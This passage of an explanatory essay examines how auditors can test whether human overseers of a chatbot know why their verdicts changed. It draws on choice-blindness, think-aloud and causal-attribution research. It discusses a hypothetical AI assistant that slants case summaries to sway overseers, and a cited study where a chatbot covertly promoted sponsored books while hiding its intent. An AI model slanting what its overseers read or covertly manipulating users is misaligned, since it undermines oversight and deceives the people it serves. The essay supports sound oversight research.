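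These questions do not suggest anything about the faces, and the interviewer never asks why. Petitmengin and colleagues think asking "why" leads people to give justifications. If a student starts explaining anyway, the interviewer leads them back to the moment, perhaps by asking how large the remembered photographs look. Finally, the student turns the real photograph over and says whether they remember anything else.

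The table shows when students detected the swaps. The totals differ slightly from those given elsewhere in the paper, but not by enough to matter.

| | After the interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly identified it later, without hesitation | 9 | 4 |
| Identified it later, less clearly | 3 | 7 |
| Never detected it | 5 | 32 |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |

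Most of the detections in the 80% therefore came out later, when the experimenters asked whether anything had seemed odd or revealed the trick. Only 32% of the interviewed students objected when they turned over the wrong face, compared with 10% in the usual condition. Some of the others may have noticed and kept quiet, as many people did in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, or worked it out only afterwards from their memory of the face.

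### How far to trust the 80%

With only 25 interviewed swaps, the true detection rate could be from about 60% to 90%. Even the low end is well above the rate for the usual question, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A bigger worry is that the interviewer knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who didn't know, but wanted to stay close to the original experiment, in which one person did both jobs. They checked that the interviewer had given no hints about the faces. They also argued that an interviewer who hoped for a detection could produce one only by helping the student remember, which was the purpose of the interview. This isn't quite right, because the interviewer might also have prompted a detection by looking expectant as the student turned the photograph over. Froese, Gould and Seth had already suggested a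 double-blind interview to evaluate such methods, a proposal that Hurlburt (2011) discusses in *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience*.

The paper also describes these long interviews only for swapped photographs. Nobody knows how often students would have rejected the right photograph after half an hour of questions about it. If a long interview makes people suspicious of whatever they see next, some of the immediate objections may reflect suspicion as well as memory.

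Even if the improvement is real, it isn't clear which part of the interview produced it. The students rehearsed their memory of both faces before seeing the wrong one, talked for far longer and answered "how" questions instead of "why" questions. Petitmengin and colleagues credit the repeated recall. If they are right, a minute spent picturing the two faces might have worked as well, but they didn't test this. The benefit didn't carry over to later choices, as interviewed students caught no more of the swaps that followed the interview.

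There seems to be no direct replication. In the nearest follow-up, *Reducing Choice-Blindness?* (2022), Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin thought that experienced meditators might already have the skills the interview draws on. In their online version of the face task, 31 meditators detected 63.4% of the swaps and 35 non-meditators detected 38%. People who take up meditation may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that meditation caused the difference. Everyone explained their choice before the photograph reappeared, so the non-meditators' low rate suggests that asking for an explanation first doesn't help much unless people also try to recall what they saw.

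### Remembering a choice without knowing its cause

One student, Rodolphe, chose a face in two seconds and described the choice for 17 minutes. He remembered the contrast between the woman's dark hair and white skin, and feeling frustrated, like a weight on his chest, that his school didn't have more women like her. He then described a tall photographer taking her picture while she sat on a bar stool, probably in a small town. When he turned the photograph over, he said, "It's not the one I chose."

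He clearly remembered the face. But during the interview he remarked, "I exacerbate all these things for you to understand", and he changed his mind about whether he was still frustrated while looking at the other woman. The interview can't show which of these thoughts he had during the two seconds, or which determined his choice.

The students remembered their choices well enough to expose the swap, but this doesn't show that their descriptions of how they chose were reliable, as Petitmengin and colleagues argue it does. A shopper in the stockings study could have remembered which pair she picked without knowing that its position affected her. Similarly, if the overseer remembers failing the painkiller answer in March, the auditor can rely on her to spot a false record of that verdict, but not necessarily to know why she passed the answer in September.

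Three of the students who never detected the swap had given especially detailed and consistent accounts. The researchers suggest that these students had chosen by how a face made them feel, so they had no clear image to compare with the photograph. That is plausible, but it would make detecting a swap a poor test of whether someone's account of their choice is accurate. The researchers propose a better test, which is to compare where people say they looked first with a recording of their eye movements.

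In *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, Mouratidou argues that people in these experiments are blind to the manipulation, not to their choice, and she prefers the term "manipulation blindness". The interview result fits her view, since many of the students could still recover their choice, but it doesn't show how much they knew about what caused that choice.

In *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2013), Bitbol and Petitmengin defend the method more generally. They say that nobody can directly compare an experience with a report of it, so interviewers have to rely on agreement between people and on signs such as posture and the rhythm of speech. They may be right about experiences, but the auditor wants to know about a cause, and the company can test for that by varying the assistant's summaries.

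### Thinking aloud

Another way to avoid relying on memory is to ask people for their thoughts while they are still making the judgment. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they are attending to at the time, but lose much of it within seconds once their attention moves on. If asked later, they have to search their memory, and if the question is about something they never attended to, they can only guess.

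Thinking aloud means voicing thoughts as they come, without explaining them. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2" and then "one forty four". An overseer judging the painkiller answer in March might have said, "Four grams, that seems high." The auditor would have learned more from that remark than from a note saying that the answer broke the rule on medical advice.

Such reports can match behavior closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated the rule they were following each time they placed a card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, saying a rule aloud may commit a person to following it.

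Thinking aloud still leaves out a good deal. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that such a record is reliable "only for what it positively contains". People have fewer steps to report once a task becomes routine, as grading may be for someone who has judged hundreds of answers.

Ericsson and Simon also blame the questions in many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Some questions came too long after the event. Others were easy to answer without remembering anything, such as one that told people they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. Others asked how people would have reacted under different conditions, which they could not remember because it had never happened. This last objection also applies to the counterfactual question format.

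More specific questions can bring out things that general ones miss. In several experiments, people learned a list of word pairs faster if earlier lists had given them a useful linking word. When asked informally afterwards, they reported no such links. Dean and Martin instead showed people each item again and asked exactly what had come to mind, and most reported at least one linking word. Seeing the items again might have suggested some of these links for the first time, but differences in learning speed were consistent with their reports.

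### Does talking change the judgment?

According to *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), experiments show that thinking aloud doesn't change the sequence of people's thoughts, as long as they only voice them. But explaining those thoughts to someone else often changes how well people perform, usually for the better. They have to organize their ideas and make them intelligible, so they may switch to a more methodical approach that is easier to describe.

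Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that even thinking aloud can change how accurately people answer. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared those who thought aloud with those who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made students 20 percentage points more accurate at choosing the better of two gambles, but 14 points less accurate at adding three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no reliable effect on accuracy with anagrams or visual puzzles.

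Students may have worked harder on the gambles because someone was listening, while talking may have made it harder to keep the partial sums in mind. These are the researchers' guesses, and only six students did each task in each condition. But Ericsson and Simon's theory had implied that the gambles would not show such effects. Russo and colleagues therefore recommend always including a silent group for comparison.

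Looking for reasons may change a judgment. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked some of 49 students to analyse why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams. These students' preferences agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' preferences did. Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when students chose college courses.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons can improve a preference, but suspect that people often do well enough without doing so. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that the distortion from giving reasons is most likely in people who know little about the subject, and that experts' reasons tend to agree with their feelings. An experienced overseer may therefore be at less risk than a new one. An overseer also applies a rule, and her company has less use for an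 unexplained verdict than a shopper has for an unexplained preference in jam.

### Questioning the overseer

Nobody seems to have tested a complete interview about a verdict that really changed. The experiments directly support some ways of conducting one, while others are only sensible precautions.

The best time to start is March, when the overseer first judges the painkiller answer. She can record her verdict before her reasons, so that looking for reasons can't alter the verdict. The evidence for early reports comes from laboratory tasks, and putting the verdict first is an inference from the jam experiments. The safeguard is incomplete, because Russo and colleagues found that merely expecting to describe their thoughts afterwards sometimes changed how people performed. The company could test for this by asking for reasons in a random half of cases and comparing the verdicts with those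 in the other half.

Speaking may also capture more than typing. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test experiment in which people gave fewer and different responses when writing than when speaking, apparently because they censored themselves more. No one has tested whether overseers do the same.

Before the interview, the auditor should check the stored verdicts against the system's logs, a precaution that needs no experiment to support it.

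The auditor can then ask what she remembers before showing her anything, for example, "Do you remember an answer about a painkiller dose? What did you decide?" Petitmengin and colleagues tested such recall only as part of their long interview, and only minutes after the choice. But Russo and colleagues found a risk in showing people the original problem. Students who had just added numbers in their heads made an average of 7.6 statements about how they had done it if they could see only their answer, and 13.3 if they could see the problem. Students who had thought aloud while adding made 10.1. The researchers suspect that some of the extra statements were reconstructions, though the students who thought aloud may also have left out some steps.

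After six months, the overseer may remember nothing until she sees the chatbot's answer again. The auditor should then show it to her, but only after noting what she said without it, and should reveal the recorded verdict last. Mentioning that records are sometimes wrong may also help, since Marchant and colleagues found that people report more swaps when they have reason to doubt the experimenter.

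The auditor should next ask what happened ("What did you look at first? Did you read the summary before or after the answer? When did you know you would pass it?") and only then ask why. Asking why invites the overseer to defend her verdict, which may bias her memories or strengthen her view. Nobody has tested this order on its own.

When the auditor does ask about causes, an open question should come before a list. If the person being asked first hears "Could the assistant's summary have affected you?", she may mention the summary only because the auditor did. But an open question alone will miss influences she doesn't think of as influences, so the auditor can follow it by asking about the rule, conversations with colleagues, the summaries, the order of the cases and tiredness. The word-pair experiments support asking specific questions, but asking the open question first is an inference.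 A "yes" to any item gives the auditor something to investigate, but a "no" doesn't rule the item out, since the shoppers denied that position had affected their choices when it had.

Ideally, the interviewer won't know which cause the company suspects. Someone who has already found slanted summaries may spend most of the interview on them. One person could examine the logs while another conducts the interview from a fixed list of questions. Keeping the interviewer uninformed is a standard precaution in research, but Petitmengin and colleagues decided against it, so we can't tell from their results how much difference it makes.

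The interviewer should also say at the start that "I don't know" is a useful answer. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. This is only one case, and nobody seems to have tested whether permission to say "I don't know" makes explanations of changed verdicts more accurate. But a long interview could have the same effect on an adult. The students in the elicitation interviews produced an average of 2,900 words about choices that had taken them about three seconds.

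People often have some sense of how reliable a memory is, so the auditor can ask the overseer to separate what she remembers from what she is working out. She might say, "I remember thinking the dose looked high in March. I'm only guessing that I read the rule differently." The auditor can check whether her March notes mention the dose, and shouldn't record the different reading of the rule as the cause of her changed verdict.

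## How can explanations be checked against known causes?

An overseer can carefully separate what she remembers from what she is guessing and still be wrong about both. To find out how often overseers are right about why their verdicts changed, an auditor needs cases where evidence other than their own account establishes the cause.

Common sense is sometimes enough to check an explanation. Graham and Coppock give the example of a skydiver who survives a jump with a parachute, where nobody needs an experiment to know what would have happened without it. Changes of opinion are rarely so clear. In late 2019, Graham and Coppock asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump. They also asked how respondents would have answered if they hadn't known about Trump withholding military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. About 72%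 gave the same answer to both questions, and the average difference was only 0.16 on a seven-point scale. These people may have been right, but nobody can check their answers because the survey had no comparison group that hadn't heard the news.

An auditor can choose at random which overseers encounter a suspected influence and use the rest as a comparison group. The auditor can also test whether outsiders explain the changed verdicts as well as the overseers do, and plant a few false records to learn how often overseers defend a verdict they never gave.

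### Randomizing a suspected influence

Some patients who take statins, which lower cholesterol, blame them for muscle pain. A patient whose legs ache after starting the drug has a plausible explanation but can't tell whether the pain would have come anyway. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 trials that randomly assigned 123,940 people to a statin or a placebo without telling them which. Over about four years, 27.1% of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on the placebo. The drug made a clear difference only in the first year, when reports were 7% more common with the statin. The statin therefore caused about 7 of every 107 reports that year from people taking it, or about one in 15.

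Those patients reported their symptoms, but an auditor also needs to know what people think caused them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book, most of them with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was told to promote them, 61.2% did, so the promotion was responsible for more than half of those choices. Yet only 22.3% of the people who used this chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% noticed a bias.

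People can notice a bias without believing that it affected them, so the auditor should ask overseers both whether the assistant seemed slanted and what changed their verdict.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company gives all its overseers an AI assistant that summarises cases. A random half get summaries that lean towards leniency, and the other half get neutral ones. No overseer knows which version they have. Each half regrades 1,000 old cases, and the auditor asks for an explanation whenever a new verdict differs from the old one.

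| | Slanted assistant | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changed verdicts | 300 | 200 |
| Changes that overseers blame on the assistant | 60 | 10 |

Because the company assigned the assistants at random, memos, tiredness and chance should change about as many verdicts in one half as in the other. These causes produced about 200 changes in the neutral half, so about 100 of the 300 changes in the slanted half are due to the slant. Before reading any explanations, the auditor can say that each of those 300 changes has a 33% chance of being due to the slant.

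Overseers with the neutral assistant blamed it for 10 of their 200 changed verdicts, though it had no slant to cause them. Overseers with the slanted assistant blamed it for 60 changes. If they explained their 200 ordinary changes in the same way as the neutral group, they blamed it wrongly for 10 of those 60, and the other 50 were due to the slant. They would therefore have attributed 50 of the 100 excess changes to the assistant and given other reasons for the remaining 50.

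In this example, if an overseer blames the assistant for a change, the probability that the slant caused it rises from 33% to 83% (50/60), so blame is strong evidence. If she explains the change in another way, the probability only falls to 21% (50/240).

Now suppose that overseers with the neutral assistant had blamed it for 40 of their 200 changes. Both groups would then blame the assistant for 20% of changes. In the slanted group, 40 of the 60 blamed changes would be ordinary ones, so the probability that the slant caused a blamed change would be 20/60, or 33%. The probability for the group's other changes would be 80/240, also 33%, so the interviews would not help identify which changes the slant caused. The slanted group's interviews could still be the same, word for word, as in the first version, so we would need the neutral group's answers to discover this.

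The 83% depends on both groups explaining ordinary changes the same way, and they may not. An overseer who catches one slanted summary may start blaming the assistant for ordinary changes too. If the slanted group wrongly blamed the assistant for 20 ordinary changes instead of 10, only 40 of the 60 changes blamed on it, or 67%, would be due to the slant. The count of 100 excess changes is also uncertain. With 1,000 independent cases in each group, the true figure could easily be from about 60 to 140. The range would be wider if only a few overseers did all the grading, because each would bring the same habits to many cases.

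### Why nobody can say which 100

Randomization lets the auditor estimate how many changes the slant caused, but not identify which ones. To know whether the slant changed a particular verdict, the auditor would have to see the same overseer judge the same case at the same moment with each version of the assistant. The auditor sees only one of these verdicts and can't tell the 100 excess changes from the other 200.

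Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, illustrate the problem with Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, headaches disappear within half an hour for 30% of people who take aspirin and 12% of those who don't. That is enough for Ann to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she takes it and her headache goes away, the trial can't show whether the aspirin cured her. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, it caused 18 of every 30 recoveries among people who took it, or 60%. But it could also have caused all 30 and prevented 12 other people from recovering, and the trial's results would be the same. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial of the same kind couldn't narrow that range.

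The invented example also assumes that the slant prevented no changes. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention" (Tian and Pearl, 2013, *Probabilities of Causation*). With it, the probability that a change was due to the slant is (300 − 200)/300, or 33%. Without it, 33% is the lowest possible value, and the highest, by Tian and Pearl's formula, is 100%.

The assumption is doubtful for overseers, because a summary with a lenient slant can easily prevent a change of verdict. An overseer who passed an answer in March, and would have failed it in September after reading a fair summary, may pass it again because the summary is slanted.

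Counting each direction separately deals with much of this problem. Suppose the neutral group's 200 changes consist of 100 from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" and 100 the other way, while the slanted group's 300 consist of 250 and 50. The totals still differ by 100, but the slant has now caused 150 changes towards leniency and prevented 50 towards strictness, so it is responsible for half of the 300 changes instead of a third. If overseers still wrongly blame the assistant for 5% of ordinary changes, a change they blame on the assistant has about an 88% chance of being due to the slant. For a change they explain otherwise, the chance is 41%, nearly twice the earlier figure. This version also assumes that nobody noticed the slant and became stricter to compensate.

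A total can even be misleading about what caused individual cases. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example in which a treatment lowers the overall rate of an outcome from 45% to 25%. It raises the rate from 10% to 40% in one half of the population but lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Among 1,000 treated people, 250 have the outcome. Of these, 200 are in the first half, where only 50 would have had it without the treatment. The treatment is therefore responsible for at least 150 of the 250 outcomes, or 60%. An assistant could likewise reduce the total number of changed verdicts and still be responsible for most of those that remain.

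Some courts ask whether an exposure at least doubled a person's risk of disease, because it is then more likely than not to have caused the disease. Dawid and colleagues warn that a smaller increase doesn't show that the probability of causation is below 50%. In the invented example, the slant raised the number of changes by only half, but it could still be more likely than not to have caused a given change, as the separate counts for each direction illustrate.

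An influence can also cause a change that would have happened without it. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* separates disease cases that would not have occurred without an exposure from those the exposure produced but that would have occurred later anyway. Suppose a slanted summary changes an overseer's verdict, but a colleague's argument would have changed it that afternoon if the summary hadn't. That change isn't among the 100 excess ones. If she blames the assistant, she is counted as wrong in the calculation, though she has correctly described what happened. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to confuse the excess share of cases with the probability that an exposure contributed to one person's disease. The 83% is the probability that the verdict would have stayed the same with a neutral assistant, and the probability that the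 slant played some part could be higher.

An auditor can get a little closer to individual cases by repeating the randomization within one person. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* describes trials in which each patient took a statin in some periods and a placebo in others. Average symptom scores were 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo, so the drug made no detectable difference. A company could similarly switch each overseer's assistant at random between slanted and neutral from week to week. It would learn which overseers the slant affects most, but not which of their verdicts the slant changed. The slant might also still affect overseers in their neutral weeks, because people in the experiment with light and dark cells kept repeating an AI's mistakes after they had stopped using it.

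### Could a colleague have guessed the cause?

An overseer who correctly blames the assistant for her changed verdict may only be making a good guess. To find out, the auditor can give the overseer's colleagues the same case files, including both verdicts and the summary she read but not her explanation, and ask them what changed her verdict. Their accuracy is the observer baseline that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The randomized cases suit this test because the auditor can score the overseer's answers and her colleagues' answers in the same way.

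Even if the colleagues also blame the assistant for 60 changes in the slanted group and 10 in the neutral group, the interviews may still add something to the files, because the two sets of answers could be right about different cases. To check, the auditor should look at the changes that colleagues blamed on something else. If the overseers still blame the assistant for more of these in the slanted group than in the neutral one, they know something that the files don't show.

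The experiments by Morris and colleagues, who paid observers for accuracy, are a good model for a fair comparison. When people chose between homes, their own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights they had used as observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much. Overseers will probably have a smaller advantage over observers in explaining the effects of a slanted summary, because people choosing homes were reporting on features they had deliberately compared.

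The colleagues should see only what the overseer saw. If they also read the full conversation, they may notice that the summary left out the user's heavy drinking. This would help the company find the slant, but it would no longer be a fair test of what the overseer knows about her own verdict.

### Slow influences and convenient answers

Overseers who score well on one influence may not score well on another. If the company introduces a slant suddenly, overseers may notice that the summaries read differently. If the slant grows over six months, they may have no such moment to remember, as with the gradual drift in the experiments by Glickman and Sharot. Overseers who admit half of the changes caused by a sudden slant may well admit fewer of those caused by a slow one. Their score is also weak evidence of whether they can recognise the effects of tiredness.

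The company could make the planted slant grow gradually, but overseers would then spend months with an assistant that the company knows is misleading them. Even in a short test, the company should use old cases and keep the resulting verdicts from affecting how the chatbot treats real users.

Once overseers hear that the company is testing the assistant, they may also start blaming it because that seems the safe answer. In the invented example, suppose they blame it for a fifth of the changes they would previously have explained in another way. The number of blamed changes rises from 60 to 108 in the slanted group, and from 10 to 48 in the neutral group. Overseers now admit 60 of the 100 excess changes instead of 50, which looks like better self-knowledge. But the probability that a blamed change is due to the slant falls from 83% to 56% (60/108). The auditor can detect this only by continuing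 to interview the neutral group.

### Planting false records

A slanted assistant causes real changes in overseers' verdicts, which the overseers can then be asked to explain. An auditor can also test whether an overseer will explain a change that never happened. The auditor alters copies of a few old verdicts, mixes them with accurate copies, and asks the overseer about all of them. Wu used a similar method with people rating chatbot answers.

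The accurate records show how often overseers raise false alarms. Overseers who reject 40% of the false records and 35% of the accurate ones can barely tell the two apart. If they instead reject almost none of the accurate ones, their objections are informative, and the auditor can estimate how many errors they miss. Suppose software faults created 50 of the 1,000 apparent changes in the company's files. These overseers would catch 20 and give reasons for the other 30, so about 3% of the 980 changes they accepted would never have happened.

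This doesn't tell the auditor how many explanations of real changes are wrong. An overseer may also notice an error without mentioning it, so before revealing which records were false, the auditor should ask her whether any looked wrong.

### Deceiving the staff

*Unringing the bell*, a paper on experiments that give people false memories, describes ethical problems with deception. People can't give fully informed consent if the researchers hide what the study is about. They may go on believing something false. When they learn the truth, they may feel foolish or betrayed and trust scientists less.

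These problems are worse at work. A volunteer can leave an experiment, but an employee can't easily refuse an audit, and she may worry that her manager will find out she defended a verdict she never gave. She will also have good reason to distrust the next file she sees. That distrust may help her catch real errors, but it makes later tests harder to interpret.

Wu's raters learned about the deception afterwards and could withdraw their data, but none did. According to the paper's ethics statement, the deception "poses no foreseeable harm". That is reasonable for people who spend a few minutes comparing answers about Lucifer or Columbus. But the paper also cites experiments in which swaps changed people's later views, and an overseer's later verdicts can affect real users.

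The usual remedy is debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception and correct any false information. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, tested this with 1,547 people who read invented news stories about COVID-19, such as one claiming that coffee protects against severe symptoms, and were then told exactly what was false. A week later, fewer people believed or remembered the stories than before, and the small effects on their health plans had disappeared. Everyone was debriefed, so the study can't show how much would have faded without it. Greene and Murphy also stress that the correction has to be specific, because telling people only that some material was false is typically not enough.

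A planted record concerns something the overseer supposedly did, so *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* is a closer comparison. Twenty people saw doctored videos of themselves performing actions they had never performed. After the debriefing, their belief that they had performed these actions fell to the level for other actions they hadn't performed, but their memories only partly followed this pattern. People can apparently keep some memory of an event after they stop believing it happened, as when adults still remember seeing Father Christmas.

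Neither experiment asked people to argue for a position. An overseer who defends a false "acceptable" may come up with a good argument for leniency, one that is just as good after she learns that the record was false. She may then sincerely accept the correction and still remain more lenient. The e-book experiment offers slight evidence of this. People chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, perhaps because some people wanted the book regardless of what had led them to it.

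Debriefing may not repair people's feelings either. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* reports an experiment in which researchers made participants feel excluded and then debriefed them. The debriefing did not restore their mood, and some of the effects lasted at least several hours. An overseer who feels tricked by her employer may stay upset longer.

A company can avoid much of the deception by telling overseers beforehand that some records in a session will be false and letting them decline to take part. People who expect false records catch more of them, as in the online experiment Vogel summarises. The company would therefore probably underestimate how many errors overseers miss in ordinary work, but even a low estimate would be useful.

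Whether or not it gives a warning, the company should alter only copies of closed cases and keep the results out of performance reviews. The auditor should show each overseer the true verdict for every altered record before she returns to work. A week later, the company can have her grade similar cases and compare her verdicts with those of overseers who saw only accurate records. If her verdicts have moved towards the false ones, the debriefing hasn't worked and the company should stop planting false verdicts.
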